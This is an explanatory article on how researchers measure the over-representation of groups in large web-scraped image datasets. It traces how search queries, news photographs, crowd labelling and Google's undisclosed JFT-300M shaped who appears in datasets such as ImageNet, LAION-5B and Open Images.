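# Who is in large web image datasets, and whether scale changes it

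## How over-representation in an image dataset is measured

Image datasets are collections of pictures that developers use to train and test computer vision systems, which recognise, describe or generate images. The largest hold billions of pictures copied from the web, many of them showing people. When researchers count these people, they usually find more white faces and more men than they would if the groups were evenly split or matched the world's population. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) put the share of white faces at 50 to 60% and the share of men at 57 to 70% in a sample from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of images with accompanying text. Figures like these depend on how researchers sort the faces and what they compare the results with.

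A training dataset is the set of examples from which a model learns. In the simplest case, each picture has a label, such as "nurse" or "bicycle". The model predicts the label, and the training software compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Developers often train a model in two rounds. The first, called pretraining, is general and uses a very large dataset. The second uses a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a particular task, such as reading facial expressions. Many otherwise unrelated products can therefore depend on the same pretraining dataset.

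Developers build a web-scraped dataset by running software that copies images from websites, usually without asking the people shown. Crowd workers, whom an online platform pays per small task, may then label the images or check labels assigned by software, so a dataset can be both web-scraped and crowd-labelled. The organisers of a recruited dataset choose whom to invite and can ask each person's age, gender and race. Scraped images rarely come with this information. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* that developers often rely on data gathered for another purpose or on whatever was available on the internet.

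Datasets can lack variety even when their collectors choose the participants. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) reviewed facial expression datasets from the internet, the media and laboratories, and found that most collectors had not taken diversity into account. A few had deliberately picked one group, as in JAFFE, which shows only Japanese women.

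### Share, count and baseline

A group's count is the number of images or people that belong to it. Its share is the number of its people divided by the total number of people in the dataset. A group's count can grow while its share stays the same, as when a dataset's total number of people and its number of Black faces both grow tenfold.

Neither number is enough to call a group over-represented. That takes a baseline, the fraction with which to compare the share, and the representation ratio combines the two:

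representation ratio = share in the dataset ÷ baseline

A ratio of 1 is parity, a higher ratio is over-representation, and a lower ratio is under-representation. The same calculation is used outside AI. *A Resource for Measuring Disparity*, a guide on the state of Utah's justice website, compares minority residents' share of the general population (22%) with their share of the prison population (36%), which gives a ratio of about 1.6. White residents make up 78% of the population and 59% of prisoners, a ratio of about 0.76.

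The following example uses an invented dataset of 1,000 faces from four groups, A to D, and invented national and world populations. If the baseline is equal shares, each group should make up 25% of the dataset. The internet-user baseline for a group is its share of the world population, multiplied by the fraction of the group that is online and divided by the fraction of the world population that is online.

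Suppose that 90% of group A, 77% of B, 36% of C and 70% of D use the internet. These rates are based on regional figures from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Its *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports that 88 to 93% of people are online in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, 77% in Asia-Pacific, 36% in Africa and 70% in the Arab States. About 70% of the invented world's population is then online. Group C has 20% of the population, so it makes up 20% × 36% ÷ 70%, or about 10.3%, of internet users.

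The last four columns give the representation ratio, with the baseline in brackets.

| Group | Faces | Share | Equal shares | National population | World population | Internet users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | 55% | 2.20 (25%) | 0.85 (65%) | 3.67 (15%) | 2.85 (19.3%) |
| B | 250 | 25% | 1.00 (25%) | 4.17 (6%) | 0.45 (55%) | 0.41 (60.5%) |
| C | 120 | 12% | 0.48 (25%) | 0.80 (15%) | 0.60 (20%) | 1.17 (10.3%) |
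| D | 80 | 8% | 0.32 (25%) | 0.57 (14%) | 0.80 (10%) | 0.80 (10.0%) |

The faces are the same in every column, and only the baseline changes. Group A's share of the faces is more than three and a half times its share of the world population but less than its share of the national population. Group B is exactly at parity, four times over-represented, or at less than half its expected share, depending on the baseline. Group C is under-represented on three baselines and slightly over-represented relative to internet users, but only because so few of its members are online. Reporting only that last ratio would make C's exclusion from the internet look like a surplus of C faces.

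How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the group. ITU (2026) estimates that 79% of men and 74% of women use the internet. If the world has about as many women as men, women are roughly 48% of internet users, so replacing an equal split with an internet-user baseline barely changes their ratio. The choice matters far more for people concentrated in poor countries, since 93% of people in high-income countries are online but only 32% in low-income ones. Even an internet-user baseline doesn't measure who has pictures on public websites, where scraping software collects its images.

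A baseline of equal shares depends on how many categories the researcher uses. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sort faces into six racial groups, so they compare the white share of LAION-5B with a "balanced" 16%, about one sixth, and find it is between 3 and 4 times as large. One of their two classifiers originally separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, but they merged the two groups. With seven groups, the baseline would have been about 14%, and white faces would have looked more over-represented in the same pictures.

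The right baseline depends on what the dataset is for, and the word "representative" does not settle it. Chasalow and Levy (2021) show in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that some researchers use it for a proportional match with a population and others for equal numbers from every group. "Representation bias" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a sample departs from the true proportions, or that a small group gets worse results from a model even though the sample matches those proportions exactly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard draw a related distinction between a "miniature" of the population and "coverage", which they liken to Noah's Ark because every relevant kind of person must be included, in whatever proportion.

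A company that wants its software to work for every group of users has a reason to prefer coverage or equal shares. Someone asking whether scraping leaves out people who are on the internet would compare the dataset with internet users. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) defines representativeness relative to a target vector v, which the collector can choose on any basis. The smaller the distance between v and the dataset's actual average make-up, the more representative the dataset is. With v = (0.3, 0.7), for instance, the ideal dataset is 30% male and 70% young.

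Matching a target on several attributes at once is even harder. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. The attempt could handle only one attribute at a time, because balancing race and gender together would have left too few pictures in some subgroups.

### Unequal shares, associations and missing combinations

Researchers call unequal group shares in a dataset representational bias. A single ratio describes only one group, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues borrow measures of the whole mix from ecologists, who use them to describe how varied the species in a habitat are. Richness is the number of groups present. Evenness is how equally the dataset is divided among them. A dataset that is 45% white, 45% Black and 10% Indian has a richness of three but is uneven. Dominance is the share of the largest group, such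 as the 95% of people in a dataset who are between 20 and 25. This is narrower than the social sense of dominance, in which a group also holds more power in the societies the data comes from.

A dataset can have equal shares of each group and still tie groups to particular concepts, which an overall head count would not reveal. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of women's and men's faces, but most of the smiling faces might be women's and most of the scowling faces men's. This is usually called stereotypical bias. *Biased Heritage* (2025) reports it in AffectNet and other facial-expression datasets, where more women are labelled happy and more men are labelled angry.

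One way to measure such a tie is Ducher's Z, the statistic in *Unmasking LAION-5B*. It compares how often a group and a concept occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Write p(g) for the group's share, p(y) for the concept's share and p(g,y) for the share of faces that have both. When the pairing is more common than chance,

Z = [p(g,y) − p(g)p(y)] ÷ [min(p(g), p(y)) − p(g)p(y)]

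If 500 of 1,000 faces are women's and 400 are happy, we would expect 200 happy women by chance, and there could be at most 400. If the dataset has 300, then Z = (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5, halfway between no association and the strongest possible positive association. When the pairing is rarer than expected by chance, the formula divides by the largest possible shortfall instead, so the minimum Z is −1.

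Some gaps appear only where attributes combine, which researchers call intersectional bias, and checking attributes singly or in pairs can miss them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 faces, of which 500 are women, 120 are Black and 200 are over 60. If the three attributes were independent, there would be 24 older Black people, 60 Black women, 100 older women and 12 older Black women. But if all 24 older Black people were men, the dataset would have no older Black women, even though the counts for each attribute and each pair could still be the same.

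Dominguez-Catena and colleagues test age with race, gender with age, and gender with race, but not all three together. They also leave out groups that make up less than 1% of the dataset, because Z is unreliable for groups that small. Both choices are sensible for a sample of this size, but they mean that the study has no figure for older Black women.

### Self-reported race, perceived race and skin type

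A count "by race" may use self-reported race, perceived race or skin type. Self-reported race is how people describe themselves, and collectors normally have to ask for it. Perceived race is judged from a picture by a human rater or, for very large datasets, by a classifier, which makes its own errors. Skin type rates only how light or dark the skin looks. A woman may describe herself as Black, a rater may think she is Latina, and a skin scale may give her the same rating as someone from southern India. None of these records is necessarily wrong, but counts based on them would differ.

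Dermatologists devised the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, the older of the two common skin scales, to estimate how easily a person burns in the sun. *FACET* is a set of 32,000 images that Meta's researchers annotated to test vision models for fairness. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues rejected the Fitzpatrick scale for this work because it separates darker skin tones poorly and had proved unreliable for rating photographs. They used the ten-step Monk scale instead, which was designed with computer vision in mind.

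Rating skin tone still takes judgement on a scale with more steps, because lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph and the rater's own skin tone can affect the rating. Gustafson and colleagues therefore had three people rate each person, asked each rater to choose at least two neighbouring steps, and kept the spread of answers instead of a single value. They also warn against treating skin tone as a stand-in for race or ethnicity. They left race out, arguing that it is not visually salient and that misclassifying people can distress them.

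Raters recorded "perceived gender presentation", since a picture cannot establish a person's gender, and could answer that they were unable to tell. They saw 67% of the people as having more stereotypically male attributes and 21% as having more stereotypically female ones. The answer was unknown for 11%, and 95 people out of about 50,000 fell outside the binary. If only the two large groups are counted, the male share rises from 67% to about 76%, so a published share is hard to interpret without an explanation of how the unknowns were treated.

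### Whether to sort people by race at all

Some researchers object to classifying people in images by race and gender at all. Race is a social classification whose boundaries differ between countries and change over time, but software that assigns one of six races to a face treats it as a fixed physical trait, an old and discredited idea. Labelling people male or female treats gender the same way. In *SoUnD Framework*, a Google guide to analysing how datasets represent people, Díaz, Dev and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They decline to give a standard list of identities, and they criticise fairness evaluations that ignore how societies construct race.

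Statistics by race have also been used to do direct harm. Chasalow and Levy recount that in the 1880s, American life insurers charged African Americans the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers justified this with census and mortality figures. They argued that the racial differences in these figures, which followed slavery and continuing discrimination, were permanent.

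The argument for recording people's age, race and gender is that nobody can show a group is missing without counting. If a dataset contains almost no older Black women, refusing to record these attributes does not correct the gap and makes it impossible to demonstrate. Díaz and colleagues ultimately accept this argument and regard describing how data represents people as a necessary part of finding the risks to them.

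The reply seems right, but some audits go further than it justifies. It supports counting people across whole datasets with labels that researchers openly call perceived, but not assuming that the labels are true of each person or building a product that guesses strangers' race. Using skin type instead avoids some of the trouble, but it cannot show that a dataset lacks Indigenous or Middle Eastern people, because their skin tones overlap with those of many other groups.

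Any fixed list of categories also leaves some people uncounted. Díaz and colleagues counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones in C4, a large collection of web text. They had no figure for non-binary people because they could not reliably tell a singular "they" from a plural one.

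## News photographs, search engines and crowd workers, 2007–2014

Many early face datasets, such as the Yale Face Database (15 people) and JAFFE (10), show very few people because small teams of researchers took the photographs themselves. Five influential datasets built between 2007 and 2014 used pictures that were already online instead. Their builders wanted variety in objects, poses, lighting and backgrounds, and expected to get it by collecting more images. The first four datasets in this table had no target for any group's share of the people pictured.

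| Dataset | Published | Where the pictures came from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2007 | Yahoo News | 13,233 images |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 2008 | Seven search engines | 79.3 million images |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Several search engines | 14.2 million images by 2014 |
| COCO | 2014 | Flickr, a photo-sharing site | 328,000 images |
| CelebA | 2014 | Pictures of celebrities | More than 200,000 images |

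### Faces from the news

Researchers use Labeled Faces in the Wild to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), Huang, Ramesh and colleagues used news photographs taken for other reasons because they wanted to measure a "natural" distribution. They could have photographed volunteers in a laboratory and varied everything themselves, but they saw no good way to decide what percentage of people should have beards or wear sunglasses, or how many backgrounds should contain cars. They accepted that no single distribution is natural for every purpose and that news photographs have their own biases.

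The photographs came from an earlier project. For *Names and Faces in the News* (2004), Berg, Berg and colleagues collected about half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News over roughly two years. The captions they reprint are from 2002 and 2003 and name people such as Donald Rumsfeld, Kate Winslet and the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt. The collection had hundreds or thousands of pictures of a few people, including President George W. Bush, but only one or a few pictures of many others.

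Huang and colleagues ran the Viola-Jones detector, a program that marks the parts of a picture that look like faces, on these photographs. An operator then deleted the detector's mistakes, copies of pictures already in the dataset, and any face they could not name from the caption or general knowledge. This left 5,749 people, of whom 4,069 appear only once.

The naming rule probably affects who is in the dataset more than detection by this program does, although *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the dataset's web page, calls detection "the only constraint" on the faces. The rule admits a minister at a press conference but not the people in the crowd behind, because no caption names them.

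The builders' description of the dataset changed over time. In 2007, Huang and colleagues wrote that it had a broad mix of races, ethnicities and parts of the world. They contrasted it with BioID, a dataset of 23 people with a large white majority. The biases they listed were about lighting and camera angle. They later warned on the dataset's web page that it has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities barely appear or are missing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the dataset is broad compared with BioID but narrow compared with the world's population.

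CelebA selects for fame even more directly. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the dataset's more than eight million labels, which record features such as hair or accessories. According to *Beyond Identity* (2020), CelebA has over 200,000 images of more than 10,000 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per image. That is about 15 times as many images as Labeled Faces in the Wild but only about twice as many people. Most of the difference comes from having around 20 pictures of each person instead of two or three.

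Selection by fame probably favours young adults and people whose looks suit film and television. This is an inference from the kind of people in the dataset. It does not establish how large the effect is or which racial groups gain from it, since that depends on whose celebrities are on the list.

### English nouns as search queries

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman started building the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset with a list of words. Their paper, *80 million tiny images* (2008), examines how many pictures a computer needs before it can recognise things by simple comparison. Their method finds the 80 stored images most like a new picture and decides what it shows by a vote among those images' labels. This works only if the collection already contains similar images, so they wanted as many as possible. In their examples, the matches became much better as the collection grew from 7,900 images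 to 790,000 and then to 79 million.

The words came from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges them from general to specific, as in "organism", "person", "scientist" and "chemist". Torralba and colleagues searched for all 75,846 of its non-abstract nouns on seven search engines, including AltaVista, Google and Flickr, and downloaded up to 3,000 images per word. After eight months they had 97 million images. They removed blank images and repeats within each word, which left 79 million. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels so that the collection would fit on one hard disk.

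Nobody checked all the labels in the collection. The builders labelled a sample of 3,526 images by hand and found that accuracy fell after about the hundredth search result and settled at around 44%. They also warned that the collection was "not necessarily representative of all natural images", but their example was that objects in web images tend to be large and centred.

About 23% of the images, roughly 18 million, show people. Some were collected by searching for words such as "politician", "artist" and "taxi driver", and others by searching for the names of individuals, because WordNet lists some famous people as nouns. Torralba and colleagues mention US presidents as one of the specific classes in the collection, and every president up to 2008 was a white man. Part of the skew was therefore already in the list of queries.

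The presidents alone make little difference. With one name each and 3,000 pictures per name, the 42 men account for at most 126,000 images, or under 1% of images with people. The effect would be larger if the other named people in WordNet have a similar make-up, which is likely, but confirming it would require counting them.

The dataset's builders used every noun as a search term, including insults. In *Large Datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane report racial slurs among the labels, with pictures filed under them. The builders withdrew the dataset in response to press coverage. Searching for a slur can add more people from the targeted group to a dataset while labeling them with the insult.

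### How ImageNet's builders found and checked pictures

ImageNet also uses WordNet, but its builders had people check the results. In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues planned to collect 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of WordNet's 80,000 or so noun concepts. The first release had 3.2 million images in 12 branches, such as mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit, but no separate branch for people yet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the dataset had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

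Deng and colleagues collected ImageNet's pictures through a few search engines, though they describe the pictures as coming from the entire internet. In *Auditing ImageNet* (2019), Dulhanty and Wong name Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's Live Search, Picsearch and Flickr. An engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so its ranking determined which pictures the dataset's builders saw.

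To get past this limit, the builders searched for every synonym of a concept and then added words from broader categories. For "whippet", a breed of dog, they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average.

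Translation probably widened the mix of people somewhat, since Spanish queries can bring in pictures from Latin America and Chinese queries can bring in pictures from China. But three of the four languages are Western European, and none is Arabic, Hindi or an African language. Dulhanty and Wong object that a multilingual WordNet covers more than 200 languages. That resource came out in 2009, the same year as the ImageNet paper, so it could have helped mainly with later rounds of collection. Deng and colleagues do not report how many images each language supplied, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

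The builders then hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dulhanty and Wong put the total at about 49,000 workers over the whole project. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained it. The builders wanted diverse pictures, so they told workers to accept an object even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

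Some concepts needed more votes than others. For each concept, the builders asked at least 10 workers to vote on a sample of images, then used the results to estimate how likely an image was to match the concept given its votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence reached a set threshold. An independent group checked 80 concepts and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

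This accuracy is impressive, but it measures only whether a picture shows the named thing. If every picture under "nurse" showed a young white woman in uniform, the labels could still be 100% correct.

Deng and colleagues tested for diversity by averaging all the images for a concept into a single picture and measuring its file size after lossless compression, which shrinks a file without discarding detail. If the objects are in different positions against different backgrounds, the average is a grey blur, which makes a small file, whereas similar pictures leave a recognisable outline and a larger file. They compared ImageNet with an older dataset, Caltech101, on four mammals, including elephants and pandas, and took ImageNet's smaller files as evidence of greater variety.

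As Dulhanty and Wong point out, this method cannot measure variety in age, gender or skin type. A thousand pictures of white men in their twenties, in different poses and places, would average to a blur, so the test would rate them as diverse. A thousand passport photographs of people of every age and skin type would average to a clear face, because the eyes and mouths line up, and the test would rate them as uniform even though the people in them vary more.

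Deng and colleagues tested pictures of animals and made no claim about human diversity. Their general statements about ImageNet's diversity become misleading when readers apply them to its images of people.

### Everyday scenes on Flickr

In *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues note that the top search-engine results for "bike" show an unobstructed bicycle from the side, near the centre of a neat photograph. Software that did well on such pictures struggled with bicycles in ordinary scenes, so the team collected COCO's images from Flickr, where amateurs upload their photographs, and searched for pairs of objects. A search for "dog" tends to find portraits of dogs, while "dog + car" finds cluttered scenes with many other objects as well.

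They included at most five photographs taken by the same photographer within a short period. This limits how much of the dataset can show one person's holiday or family, but it doesn't correct for who uses Flickr.

To choose which objects to include, Lin and colleagues combined the categories of an earlier dataset with frequently used words for visible objects, and asked children aged four to eight to name everything they could see around them. They scored the resulting 272 candidates on how common they were, how useful, and how different from the others, then dropped those for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples. "Person" is one of the 91 categories that remained, and it is not subdivided by age, gender or anything else. Searching for everyday scenes probably brings in more people than searching for standard views of a scene, which Lin and colleagues observe often have nobody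 in them.

At ImageNet, crowd workers' votes decided which pictures stayed, but here the workers described pictures that the builders had already chosen. Eight workers looked at each image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it, unless later workers found a mistake. A worker who missed someone in the background could leave that person unlabelled but did not remove them from the dataset.

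### Where groups gain or lose share

A picture went through several selection steps before it entered one of these datasets. Someone had to take and publish it, the dataset's builders had to search for a matching word, and a search engine had to rank it highly enough. For some datasets, a detector also had to find the face or crowd workers had to accept the picture. The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose two groups start with equal numbers of pictures, and each of five steps keeps group A's pictures at 1.1 times the rate of group B's. Group A then ends up with 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times as many pictures as group B, which is 62% of the total. No single step in this example is very unfair, and counting the pictures in the finished dataset would not reveal which step had the largest effect.

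There is fairly good evidence about who gets photographed for news collections. News photographers follow people who hold office, compete or perform, which fits the warning on the Labeled Faces in the Wild page that the dataset has relatively few children, older people and women. It's harder to say who is overrepresented on Flickr. People without cameras or internet access could not upload pictures, which must have reduced the share of people from poor countries. But amateurs also photograph their families, so children and women may well appear more often there than in the news. Both points are inferences from how Flickr works.

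The choice of search words affects who appears in a dataset, though it does not always favour the same group. People often appear in ImageNet because they are holding or wearing the object that the builders searched for. Dulhanty and Wong used software to estimate the gender of the faces in each category. It classed 92% of those under "tench", a freshwater fish, as male and 86% of those under "bikini" as female. An otherwise identical list with more fish categories and fewer swimsuit categories would therefore produce a more male dataset.

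In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson examined image search results for occupations. According to Prabhu and Birhane's summary, the study found that the results exaggerate stereotypes and systematically under-represent women. In a dataset built from such results, exaggeration makes mostly male jobs look more male and mostly female jobs look more female. This strengthens the association between gender and work, but across many jobs the effects on women's overall share could cancel out. Systematic under-representation lowers that share. Dulhanty and Wong cite Safiya Noble's 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* on racial bias in search results.

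This evidence makes it likely that the search engines added to the skew, but it does not show by how much. The occupation study came out six years after ImageNet's first paper and seven after Tiny Images, and search rankings may have changed in between. The study also concerns job names, so it is relevant to words such as "chemist" in Tiny Images and to ImageNet's later categories of people. It is much less relevant to the thousand categories in ImageNet's annual contest, which include 120 dog breeds.

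Labeled Faces in the Wild includes only faces that a detector found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left few faces seen from the side, above or below. The detector may also have missed more people with dark skin. Prabhu and Birhane cite research in which pedestrian-detection software made more errors on people with darker skin, but detecting pedestrians is a different task from detecting faces in news photographs. Dulhanty and Wong tested a newer face detector, FaceBoxes, on 1,000 images. Its average precision, a score that combines missed faces and false alarms, ranged from about 94% for boys under 15 to 100% for several other groups. They did not break these results down by skin type.

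Even a clear gap in detection would have a limited effect on shares. If 20% of the faces in a set of photographs have dark skin, and the detector finds 80% of them and 90% of the others, the share with dark skin among detected faces falls to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.72), or about 18%. A dataset with very few dark-skinned people must therefore have lost most of them at another stage.

ImageNet's crowd workers had more room to change who appeared in the dataset. The first release kept about 600 of more than 10,000 candidate images per concept, leaving out roughly 94%. Most of those left out were probably irrelevant. But a picture needed a convincing majority of votes, which helps pictures that most workers recognise at once. This is harmless for a whippet, but for a job or a social role it could favour people who fit the workers' usual idea of who holds it.

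This effect on people is plausible, and researchers could measure it using the rejected pictures, some of which the builders kept. Russakovsky and colleagues report that workers had originally voted down about 24% of the training images for one of the contest's tasks, finding every object in a picture. If rejected pictures also survive for the categories of people, researchers could compare the faces in the accepted and rejected results for the same query. The search engine would have supplied both sets, so a difference between them would come from the workers' votes.

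## JFT-300M and the geography of web images, 2015–2019

ImageNet's builders paid tens of thousands of crowd workers to check its pictures. JFT-300M, a private Google dataset, has about 20 times as many pictures as ImageNet, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Experiments with JFT-300M gave researchers a strong reason to want larger datasets, but Google has published almost nothing about the people in it. The best evidence on who appeared in web images in these years comes from public datasets, and most of it is about which countries the images came from.

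### How Google labelled 300 million images

*Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification* (2016) describes an early version of JFT, with about 300 million web images in roughly 17,000 classes. People wrote some of its labels by hand. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) introduces JFT-300M, which Google derived from the data behind its Image Search. It has 300 million images and 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle.

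Software chose all the labels in JFT-300M. It started with more than a billion image-label pairs, such as a photograph and the word "tortoise". It kept the 375 million pairs that seemed most reliable, based on signals from web pages, connections between pages and feedback from users. Sun and colleagues estimated that about 20% of these labels were wrong. For instance, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses were labelled "tortoise". The researchers could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, because nobody had listed everything in each picture.

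Sun and colleagues calculate that checking each of a million images by hand for 1,000 categories would cost $10 million, at one cent per category per image. ImageNet's shortcuts cut that to around $100,000, or 10 cents per image. At that rate, checking 300 million images for only 1,000 categories would still cost $30 million.

The categories vary enormously in size. JFT-300M has more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. More than 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images each, and about 2,000 have fewer than 20. This matters when counting people, because a small share of a small category is only a few images. If a group made up 5% of the train conductors, the dataset would have six or seven pictures of them.

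### Why more images became the goal

Between 2012 and 2017, processors became faster and models grew, but most developers still pretrained on about a million ImageNet pictures. Sun and colleagues wanted to know what a much larger dataset would do. They pretrained the same model on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million JFT images and on all 300 million, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding the objects in COCO's everyday scenes. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images:

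performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Here b is the gain from multiplying the dataset by ten. If going from 10 million to 100 million images adds 3 points, going from 100 million to a billion adds another 3. The second step takes 900 million extra images rather than 90 million, so each one adds a tenth as much on average. Even so, Sun and colleagues saw no plateau at 300 million images.

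Earlier researchers had seen gains level off at 100 million pictures from Flickr. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models in that work were too small to benefit and that Flickr pictures were less varied than pictures from the whole web. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) supports the point about model size. Zhai and colleagues trained models on up to 3 billion images from JFT-3B, a larger version of JFT-300M. Their smallest models gained nothing from the extra data, while the largest still improved between 1 and 3 billion images. But as they added computing power, error fell along a curve that flattened out above zero, so the steady gains of 2017 were probably one part of a longer curve.

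In another 2017 experiment, Sun and colleagues compared two samples of 30 million JFT images, one covering all 18,291 categories and the other only 941 that matched ImageNet's. The samples gave nearly the same score on COCO, 31.9 and 31.2, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from having more images, not more labels. That is reasonable for object categories, but the experiment did not vary which people were in the pictures.

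None of these tests broke results down by group. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, "person" is a single category. Its score rose from 79.5 to 86.4 when Sun and colleagues replaced ImageNet with JFT-300M for pretraining. A gain that large is possible even if the model does not improve for some groups. Suppose that 90% of the people in a test belong to group A and 10% to group B. If a better model finds 88% of group A instead of 80%, and still finds only 70% of group B, the overall rate rises from 79% to about 86%. Nothing suggests that this happened with JFT-300M, but readers could not tell from the published scores if it had.

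The measure that Sun and colleagues used to track training was also skewed, because it weighted each category by how common it was in social media images. Progress on things that social media users often photograph therefore counted for more.

### What Google has disclosed about the people in JFT

There appears to be no public count of the people in JFT-300M by race, gender, age or skin type. Sun and colleagues give none, and *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) and *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which both report on models pretrained on the dataset, describe only its size, classes and imperfect labels. Outsiders cannot count the people themselves because, as *Tencent ML-Images* (2019) notes, Google had released neither the images nor the models trained on them.

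Google did examine JFT-3B for something similar. Zhai and colleagues write that they measured, for each label, the distribution of "sensitive categories" in the raw data, the cleaned data, the trained models and the labels verified by human raters. Such an analysis might show what fraction of the pictures labelled "doctor" showed women, but they give no figures with this description and do not say which categories they treated as sensitive. They also had raters help remove offensive images.

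*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the same kind of analysis for a version of JFT with about 4 billion images. Its model card, a standard summary of a model's data, uses and risks, again has no figures. According to the card, the new model performs better for all subgroups and reduces the disparities between them, but that claim is based on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity pictures, with people sorted only into men and women.

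In those tests, the researchers trained simple classifiers on top of several pretrained models to predict whether a celebrity was smiling or "attractive". Larger models had smaller accuracy gaps between men and women, but not smaller gaps in how often they predicted each trait for men and for women. The researchers found the second result unsurprising, since an accurate model reproduces whatever gap is in the labels. These results are evidence about models and celebrities, not about how many women, or people of any race, are in JFT.

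Prabhu and Birhane had complained about this secrecy in 2020, calling JFT-300M "inscrutable" and objecting that Google had not even explained what "JFT" stood for. (*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) expands it as "Joint-Foto-Tree", but adds that Google never published a datasheet, a document describing a dataset's contents and origins.) They put a question mark in place of a citation for JFT-300M, and planned to revisit it only after the dataset's creators published the details of how they had made it. They also listed the number of its images that people had consented to as zero.

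The complaint is slightly too strong about the labels, because Sun and colleagues had outlined how the software chose them. It seems fair about the people, since nobody outside Google can tell who is in the pictures or which countries, languages or websites they came from.

Prabhu and Birhane also found pictures of children, included without consent, in Open Images, a public Google dataset. They took this as a hint of similar problems in JFT-300M, which they describe as the source of Open Images. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), however, Google took the list of classes from JFT. Sharing classes is a much weaker connection than sharing pictures, so the contents of Open Images are weak evidence of what is in JFT.

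### What its sources suggest

Without a count, any statement about the make-up of JFT-300M is an inference from how Google built it. The web as a whole, like Flickr, probably had relatively few pictures of people in poor countries. If the software favoured well-connected pages, it may have given an advantage to established sites, many of them in rich countries. Feedback came from Google users, and Google Search has been largely unavailable in mainland China since 2010. There is also evidence that search results for occupations under-represent women. JFT-300M therefore probably over-represents North Americans and Europeans relative to the world's population, and probably white people too. It may also over-represent men, though this is less certain.

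The inference has several weak points. Sun and colleagues argue that JFT-300M is more varied than a Flickr dataset because it draws on the whole web. They may be right, but they do not measure how varied the people in it are. The software discarded more than 60% of the candidate pairs, which could have reduced a skew or made it worse. Almost a third of the categories are vehicles, and if people appear mainly as drivers, owners and passers-by, studies of search results for "nurse" or "chief executive" may have little relevance to them. The direction of the skew is a reasonable guess, but there is no sound way to put a percentage on its size.

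### The countries behind ImageNet and Open Images

Public datasets provide better evidence. In 2016 Google released Open Images, a list of web addresses for about 9 million images with Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their work. Prabhu and Birhane point out that such a licence covers copyright but not whether the people in a picture agreed to its use.

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, tried to find out which countries the pictures in Open Images and ImageNet came from. Using text around the images and data attached to their web addresses, they could assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images pictures. Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of those 2 million. They could locate a smaller fraction of the pictures in the 14-million-image version of ImageNet.

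The following table gives representation ratios for three countries, with approximate shares of the world's population in 2017 as the baseline.

| Country | Share of world population | Share of located Open Images pictures | Ratio | Share of located ImageNet pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3% | 32% | 7.4 | 45% | 10.5 |
| India | 18% | 2% | 0.11 | 2.1% | 0.12 |
| China | 18.5% | 1% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |

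Per person, the United States had well over a hundred times as many Open Images pictures with a known location as China. Shankar and colleagues had expected some skew, but its size surprised them. ImageNet's queries included Chinese translations, but these evidently did not bring China close to parity.

The main uncertainty is the 7 million pictures in Open Images without a known country. Pictures known to be American make up only about 7% of the dataset, and the pictures without a known country could have a very different mix. Photographers whose cameras record locations, or who add place names in English, may be easier to trace. But the mix would have to be extraordinarily different to bring India or China close to the American share, so the general pattern is probably right even if the exact shares are not.

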